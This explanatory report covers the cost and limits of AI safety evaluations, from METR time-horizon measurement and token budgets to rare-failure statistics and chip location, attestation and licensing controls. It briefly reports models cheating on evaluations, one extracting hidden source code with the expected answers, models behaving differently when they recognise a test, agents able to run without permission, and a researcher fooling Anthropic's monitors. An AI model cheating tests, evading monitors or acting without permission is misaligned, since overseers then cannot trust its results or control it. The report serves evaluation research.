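Interpreting tests of what a model can do also takes human work. If a model passes 60 per cent of a set of programming tasks, nobody can say how worrying that is until professionals have tried the same tasks. A safety evaluation therefore needs tasks, human baselines (measurements of how people perform), access to the model, compute to run it, and time. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, has published enough about its work to show where these inputs run short.

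### How METR measures a model

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with 170 tasks from software engineering and research. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

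p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because systems break, tasks need fixing, and several people check any run in which the model may have cheated.

### Too few long tasks

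In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty, but the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 to 131 days, largely because the tasks had changed.

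A rough calculation shows why having so few long tasks makes the estimated ranges so wide. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success and 1.5 hours for 80 per cent. Those two figures imply a β of two-thirds, so such a model should complete about 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks. If all 31 long tasks took 16 hours, chance alone would typically shift the measured success rate by 9 percentage points, enough to put the estimated horizon anywhere from 7 to 21 hours. Repeated runs only partly reduce this error, because a model often passes or fails a given task every time. METR's own range was wider, at 5 to 61 hours.

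In February METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already passed most of it. On 8 May, in the last logged update to its public chart, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

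| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Other evaluators have also found cheating. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported it in all its cyber capability evaluations (AISI, 2026). Adding more long tasks would therefore require more experts, both to set the baselines and to check the model's apparent successes.

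METR has also tried an approach that depends less on its task suite. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to non-public information. According to METR's summary of the findings in its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. Such evidence bears more directly on safety than a time horizon does, but evaluators can collect it only if a company gives them access.

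### What week-long baselines would take

Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks that each take a person 40 hours, with three successful attempts at each. If half of all attempts succeed, and failures last as long as successes, the experts would have to work 30 × 3 × 40 / 0.5, or 7,200 hours. The table repeats this calculation for other task lengths, using Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour from the previous section.

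| Length of each task | Expert hours | Cost | Time with 20 full-time experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,440 | $160,000 | 2 weeks |
| 40 hours | 7,200 | $800,000 | 9 weeks |
| 160 hours | 28,800 | $3.2 million | 36 weeks |

These estimates rest on invented assumptions and leave out the work of writing and checking the tasks. A frontier developer could easily pay these sums, but the delay is harder to reduce. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will grow almost fourfold in the 36 weeks that the month-long baselines take. Hiring more experts would shorten the wait, but each attempt at a month-long task still takes a month, and developers who want expert judgements for training compete with evaluators for the same specialists.

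Evaluators can save time by estimating baselines, as METR does, or by choosing long tasks that a program can score. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent recreates an existing program without seeing its source code. METR reports that agents can now complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. But it also found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A suite made only of long tasks that a program can score would therefore overstate what models can do elsewhere, because models do best on those tasks.

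### How the token budget changes the result

Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use before they count an attempt as a failure. A low limit can make a capable model look weak. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task at which the best models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. The trend in that length over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

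The effect varies widely between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when a conversation grew too long, the software replaced its earlier parts with a summary.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
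|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (benchmark's own points) |

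The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks were small partly because the usual token budgets were already high. HealthBench is a better example of a test where more tokens do not help, because every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Results also depended on whether the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. In the tests without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues still gave credit if any submission was right. Scores on most benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or last submission. An evaluator should choose the rule that fits the danger, since a hacker can see whether an attack worked, but someone following instructions for a weapon may not find out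 until much later.

### What larger budgets cost

An evaluator can get results for several budgets from one expensive run by recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The model would have failed under any lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies lower limits to finished runs in this way. Separate runs at smaller budgets would also add little cost. If each budget is a tenth of the next larger one, all the smaller runs together cost at most 11 per cent as much as the largest.

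The largest run determines the cost. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost under $60. At that average, running each task in a 228-task suite six times would cost about $14,000.

Longer tasks would cost much more, though nobody knows how much. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs is proportional to the time a human would take, raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and week-long work takes billions, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. With a power of at most 1, a 40-hour task should need no more than 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long one, or 400 million even if the hour-long task takes 10 million. However, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take an engineer weeks.

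If each run used a billion tokens at an assumed $1 per million, six runs on each of the 30 week-long tasks would cost $180,000 per model. The human baselines would cost more at first, but an evaluator can reuse them as long as the tasks stay secret and difficult enough. By the fifth model, the evaluator would have spent more on compute than on the baselines.

### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

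AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods for it. Its cyber results are somewhat encouraging, because each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. An evaluator could extend a line through the results at 1 million and 10 million tokens to 100 million.

Sampling error makes that forecast imprecise even if the line is straight. Suppose a model tries 71 tasks once each, and the larger budget raises its success rate by 10 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from about 3 to 17 points, so the forecast gain from the next tenfold increase in budget is at least as uncertain.

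Scores may also stop following the trend as the budget grows. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models eventually levelled off, and extra budget can even lower scores. In a case study in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents estimated the redshifts of galaxies. When the agents had little information about the task, more budget lowered their average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. With more information, extra budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. A forecast based on older models is also likely to be too low for a newer one that makes better use of tokens.

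Evaluators can make a more modest saving in computation by stopping runs that are likely to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes classifiers that predict, while an agent is working, whether it will succeed. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they stopped about 35 per cent of runs with 95 per cent accuracy and saved roughly 30 per cent of tokens. The measured success rate changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average. But in tests for dangerous abilities, the rare late success matters most, and a classifier trained on other agents may stop those runs before they succeed. An evaluator could use early stopping for routine comparisons and let the critical runs finish.

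### Access and testing time

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models, and in July 2026 several told Axios that this access was getting worse (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Some had days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage caps prevented large tests. Compute costs were also making more demanding benchmarks too expensive to run.

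A usage cap can limit testing more than budget does. The 30 week-long tasks above would take 180 billion tokens. At an illustrative cap of 2 million tokens a minute, the runs would take about two months, or more than eight if four testers shared the connection equally. An evaluator with a few days could run only a small part of the suite, whatever its budget. METR's existing tests, which take one to two weeks, would not fit into a few days either.

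Some tests need expensive materials too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. Each one costs $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, more than the human baselines for the week-long tasks.

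Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens. For Sol, OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards, neither of which ordinary customers get. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

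More testing time before release would not cover every danger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model would do its harm during training or internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI evaluation, supports his argument. If he is right, evaluators would need access earlier and more often, which would worsen the shortage of time.

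### Falling prices and rising costs

The cost of the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a fall of very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 a model needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27 per cent on FrontierMath. By December a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) found a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of reaching fixed scores on a general index of AI ability. Its estimates ranged from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how the data were combined, so Epoch AI's more cautious figure is a better basis for planning.

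Evaluators of frontier models do not benefit fully from falling token prices, because they have to test new abilities with the newest models. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow about sevenfold a year, and under AISI's power law the tokens needed for a task at the frontier grow four- to sevenfold a year. The cost of frontier tests would rise at the same rate unless the newest models were cheaper per token. Falling prices do help evaluators who repeat last year's tests on this year's small models.

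The falling cost of a given AI ability also makes expensive tests more informative about future misuse. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that users who can pay for more inference get a more capable system. If a model can carry out an attack only with 20 times the usual budget, well-funded attackers can use it that way first. At Epoch AI's rate, the same ability would reach the usual budget in about 16 to 22 months, so a test at the high budget would give defenders that much warning.

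### What a clean record can prove

So far the tests have measured whether a model can do something dangerous. A developer also needs to know how often the model will cause harm in ordinary use, and a serious failure may be too rare to appear in testing.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

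p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. The real rate may be far lower, but the trials alone cannot show that. The table uses AISI's average cost of $10 a run, which suits agents doing long tasks.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses | Cost at $10 a trial |
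|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 | $1 million |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 30 | $100 million |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 | $3 billion |

Short chat answers cost far less to test. At 1,000 tokens each and $1 per million tokens, 300 million answers would cost $300,000 to generate, plus the cost of a model to judge them. But for agents, a developer cannot prove by repeated testing that a disastrous act is as rare as it needs to be. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini that reached the same conclusion.

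The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Users phrase requests in ways that testers did not think of, and attackers look for prompts that work. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish and any failure to refuse.

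### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that testing only one answer per request misses many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 1.6 per cent of them when it gave its most likely answer, but 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

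To avoid drawing so many, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its activations. They collected harmful answers from that version and corrected for having made them more likely:

estimated risk = average of (p_target / p_unsafe) × harm

The ratio is the original model's probability of writing an answer divided by the unsafe version's, and harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts for one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the unsafe version must produce the same kinds of harm as the original, and the evaluator must be able to change activations and read output probabilities, neither of which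 an outside tester with an ordinary connection can do.

The method estimates the risk of a request that the tester already has. A developer also has to worry about more dangerous requests that only appear among millions of users. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a mostly Anthropic team predicted how effective the worst request would be in a larger set drawn from the same source. For each test request, they measured the probability q that the model would produce the harmful output. They converted it to a score

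ψ = −log(−log q)

and fitted a straight line between the ten highest scores and log n, where n is the number of requests among which one would expect to find a score that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger n.

For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a q of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a q of one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the most dangerous request in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time. Yet a tester who tried each of the 1,000 test requests once might have seen no harmful answers.

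Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their untuned versions. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent did, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed scores followed a bell curve.

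This accuracy is useful for deciding which dangers to investigate, but it is too rough to certify that a model is safe, since a forecast of 10 failures could mean 100 if it is off by a factor of ten. The requests in the trial came from a model that did not adapt its attacks, and most of the tests measured the probability of a set phrase or keyword instead of a complete, useful answer. The forecast also rests on only ten requests, and the most dangerous kind may be absent from the test set. Other methods can fail by estimating exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar, 2026) proposes a scoring rule that can compare such methods with the rest and penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

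### Using release as a test

A developer can gather far more trials by releasing a model in stages and monitoring it. If the monitor catches a share c of failures and finds none in n uses, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(cn). For example, if a monitor that catches 90 per cent of failures finds none in 10 million uses, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 3 million. If it catches only 10 per cent, the bound is nine times higher. Human reviewers also have to resolve the monitor's alerts.

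Staged release tests a model on real requests and costs little beyond the monitoring, but any failures have real consequences. It therefore suits harm that the developer can detect and reverse, such as an agent deleting files that have a backup. For an attack that spreads to other companies' systems, the developer has to rely on tests before release and limits on what the model can access. The developer also has to keep testing after release, because falling prices and better agent software can let users do things with the model that the original tests did not reveal.

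## Controls built into chips

Controls built into chips could apply even to developers that refuse to use tests and monitors, because anyone training a frontier model needs many thousands of AI chips. Most of these controls need little compute. How soon they take effect depends mainly on when manufacturers can add the necessary features and how many chips without those features are already running.

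| Control | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Estimates where a chip is from the delay of its signals | Servers on the network, plus software or firmware on recent chips |
| Attestation | Proves what firmware and software a chip has loaded | Security hardware, which Nvidia has built into its data-centre chips since the H100 |
| Usage limit | Restricts how many chips can work together, or stops a chip without a valid licence | New silicon, if owners are not to bypass it |
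| Repeated training | Lets an inspector check a developer's account of a training run | Firmware that records snapshots, storage, and chips that the inspector trusts |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a maximum distance between chip and landmark. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, write the distance as

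r = ½ρκc

where ρ is the shortest round-trip time measured, c is the speed of light, and κ is about two-thirds because light travels more slowly in optical fibre. Each millisecond therefore allows about 100 km. With several landmarks, the chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

Alpay and Alpay tested location checks on rented chips, using a public network of measuring probes. The probes placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. They placed an older V100, which had fewer probes nearby, within 270 km. A cruder test timed signals from a rented machine in Sofia to public servers. Its smallest circle of possible locations was 3,168 km, and it could not rule out Reykjavik. Good accuracy therefore requires probes or servers close to where the chips are supposed to be. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification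 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles. That is usually enough to identify a country but not to distinguish between neighbouring data centres.

Location verification works on recent chips without changes to their hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, which can already prove their identity cryptographically. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million.

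An owner can delay a chip's replies but cannot make them arrive sooner than light allows, so delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be. A relay is more dangerous, because an owner who extracts the chip's key can have a different machine near the landmark answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of keys. Their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests.

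Alpay and Alpay also built a fingerprint from how long each of a chip's processing units takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory. The fingerprint stayed stable through six hours of heavy use and separated two chips perfectly, but these were different products, which are easier to tell apart than two B200s. A full reading of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, too long to include in a check timed in milliseconds. A dishonest owner might therefore answer the timing check from one place and take the fingerprint in another.

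### Proving what software a chip runs

In attestation, the chip records a cryptographic summary of its firmware and settings, then signs it with an identity key fixed during manufacture. A verifier compares the summary with a list of approved values. Nvidia combines this with confidential computing. The chip works inside a protected environment, called a secure enclave, and encrypts data passing between it and the server's main processor, so the data centre's owner cannot read the data or change the program undetected. A developer could use the same technique to prove to an outsider that an agreed monitor was running beside its agents, without revealing the model's weights.

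Zhu and colleagues measured how much confidential computing slows language models on H100s in a 2024 benchmark. It reduced performance by less than 7 per cent for most typical requests, and by close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Almost all of the slowdown came from moving encrypted data between the processors, since calculation inside the chip ran at nearly full speed. If a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 7 per cent loss on all its work would delay it by less than a month, by the formula in the section on chips and memory. The benchmark covered only inference. Training across thousands of chips moves data in other ways, so the slowdown there may differ.

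Attestation identifies a program but not what it is being used for, because the same approved training software could produce a harmless model or a dangerous one.

### Limiting what a chip can do

Hardware can also enforce a rule directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes limiting how many AI chips can be connected to each other, which would leave small clusters usable but prevent large training runs. Nvidia has already sold a chip with a similar fixed limit. The H800, made for China under earlier American export rules, had less than half the H100's bandwidth between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them, so a limit on bandwidth alone can fail to stop a skilled team from training a large model.

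A licence is more flexible. The chip would periodically need a signed message from a regulator or manufacturer, and would slow down or stop without one. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

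Checking a signature takes very little compute, but mistakes would be disruptive in a large cluster, where one stopped chip can hold up all the others. If each chip wrongly failed its check once in ten years, a training run on 16,000 chips, such as Llama 3.1 405B's, would lose a chip about four times a day. The owner also has physical access to the chip and a strong motive to disable the check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* supports location checks in software, but acknowledges that tamper-proof hardware would be more secure and would probably need much more research and development.

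### Repeating part of a training run

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's promise not to train a model above a certain size or on certain data. Firmware on the chips occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in memory. The developer keeps its training data, settings and saved checkpoints, and an inspector later repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training run. The result of each stretch should match the developer's next checkpoint, and the snapshots should match weights from the declared run.

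If a share f of the stretches is false and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B were trained over 72 days, keeping 10,000 checkpoints would mean saving one about every ten minutes. At an assumed 12 bytes per parameter, for the weights and the training program's records, the checkpoints would take up 49 petabytes, a little under half of what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that falsified a tenth of its run, the inspector would have to repeat 29 of the stretches between checkpoints, adding 0.3 per cent to the run's compute. For a developer that falsified a hundredth, the inspector would have to repeat about 300 stretches, adding 3 per cent. With only 1,000 checkpoints, storage would fall to 5 petabytes, but each stretch would be ten times as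 long, and a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that falsified a hundredth would take more than a quarter of the run's compute.

When an inspector repeats a developer's calculations, the results rarely match exactly, because parallel processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. The inspector has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes among them. Reinforcement learning also requires someone to store and reproduce the model's own attempts. The inspector would see the developer's weights and data unless the repetition ran in an enclave or on a cluster that both sides controlled. The method cannot detect a run on chips that the inspector does not know about, so it has to be combined with some way of tracking chips.

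### How fast a new feature spreads

New silicon does nothing for chips already in use. Suppose that every chip sold from today carries a feature, that total computing power in operation grows g-fold a year, and that nobody retires a chip. After t years the old chips still provide the same computing power, while the total has grown by a factor of g^t. The share without the feature is therefore

1 / g^t

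| Growth in computing power (g) | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1.9 years |
| 2.6 | 38% | 15% | 6% | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% | 5.7 years |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's latest figure for chips in operation. If a memory shortage or a fall in investment slowed growth to 1.5-fold a year, reaching 90 per cent would take more than twice as long. Slower growth would give governments and researchers longer to prepare for more capable models, but would leave more of the world's compute without the control.

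Design time adds to the delay. If engineers need two years to put a feature into a chip, 90 per cent coverage at g = 2.6 takes 4.4 years from the decision. Manufacturers keep selling chips without the feature during those two years, so the uncovered stock grows almost sevenfold. A firmware update avoids this wait where the hardware supports it. At the same growth rate, chips from the last three years provide 94 per cent of all computing power, and an update that worked on all of them could cover that share as soon as owners installed it.

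Retiring old chips makes the uncovered share fall faster. If operators retire a share d of the old chips each year and total growth stays the same, the uncovered share after t years becomes ((1 − d)/g)^t. If they retire a fifth each year, the uncovered share after two years is 28 per cent instead of 44 at g = 1.5, and 9 per cent instead of 15 at g = 2.6. But operators will probably retire fewer old chips when memory is scarce and more when electricity is scarce. A retired chip may also go to a second-hand buyer and keep running somewhere less visible.

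Even a small share of chips without these controls can be enough for a secret training run. A run of 1e27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would need about 320,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. That is less than 2 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The percentages in the table therefore matter less for preventing one hidden run than for influencing what most developers do.

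### American law and Nvidia's software in late 2026

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, and it was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

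Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March allows periodic audits at the buyer's site as an alternative to location checks by signal delay. She objects that a buyer who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. A 2026 criminal case supports her objection. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, men linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers after sending the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend signal delay as a continuous first check, with video or physical inspections when something looks wrong. This combination would also suit the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, because it has too few staff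 to inspect every site.

The March version would give the department a year to require basic mechanisms, two years to assess stronger ones, and up to two more to require those. If the Act passes in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. They would then cover 90 per cent of exported computing power by about spring 2033 if that power grew 2.6-fold a year, but not until the second half of 2036 if it grew 1.5-fold.

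In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but he has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed this. Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that tracking is feasible. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States will have to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already covers more than 100,000 chips.

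Even if each of those chips were worth three H100s, they would provide only 1.5 per cent of the computing power that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or a penalty for refusing. Voltgrid News reports that the attestation behind the tool works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported earlier that Nvidia was looking for ways to support older chips, and the demonstration on H100s suggests this is possible.

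### Objections and replies

Governments and buyers worry that a tracking feature could be used to spy on a chip or switch it off. Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about alleged tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied building in any backdoor. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, quoting a clause that says the Act must not be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's function. The clause answers the objection to location checks fairly well, but it also means that officials who find a smuggled chip cannot disable it. Foster's licensing bill would close that gap, but anyone who stole the key used to sign licences could threaten many chips at once.

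In response to privacy concerns, supporters say that a location check needs only a timed answer from the chip. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the check need not send any of the user's data. That is true of the method, but existing products collect more. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a program on the customer's server that streams data about the chips' condition to a cloud service. A law could limit the required data to identity and timing, and let the customer decide whether to share the rest.

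Tampering is the most serious technical problem, and the main reply is that it would be hard to do on a large number of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. If a technician needed an hour to extract one key (an invented figure), doing it for 320,000 chips would take 160 working years. This protection would fail if someone found a software flaw that exposed every chip's key in the same way. It also does little to stop small buyers, since a group with a few dozen chips could open each one.

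Chip sellers fear delays and lost customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that new export rules add more checks for honest buyers. He said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. Location checks might increase legal sales if regulators accepted them in place of slower paperwork. They are less likely to increase sales where buyers distrust American technology, because those buyers can turn to Chinese chips.

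### Why few suppliers make control easier

A government that wants a feature in AI chips needs to persuade only the few companies that design them and make their main parts. A condition on sales by these firms reaches most new chips before they leave the factory. Control gets harder after that because, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia also sells through server makers and a few large distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. Under American rules, the original seller is generally not liable for a reseller's actions unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

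Buyers have also evaded controls at the factory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on manufacturing for Chinese firms and began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

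Chinese firms can also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they should be. The November rule limits how much computing power foreign data centres may rent to Chinese firms, but ChinaTalk's guests warn that the firms could rent from data centres inside the United States instead. Location checks are better suited to detecting smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it.

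China's domestic chip industry weakens the advantage further. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Tighter controls also give Chinese buyers more reason to choose domestic chips, which would carry only the features Beijing wanted.

### Checking an agreement between rival states

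If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, neither could rely on chips the other controlled. Chinese inspectors would have no reason to trust an attestation signed with an American company's key, and American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's. Each side would need evidence it could reproduce itself. Delay measurements come close to this, because a third country could run the landmarks and publish the times. The two sides could also repeat parts of a training run on a jointly controlled cluster. They would then not have to trust the developer's chips for the calculation, but they would still need to trust the snapshots.

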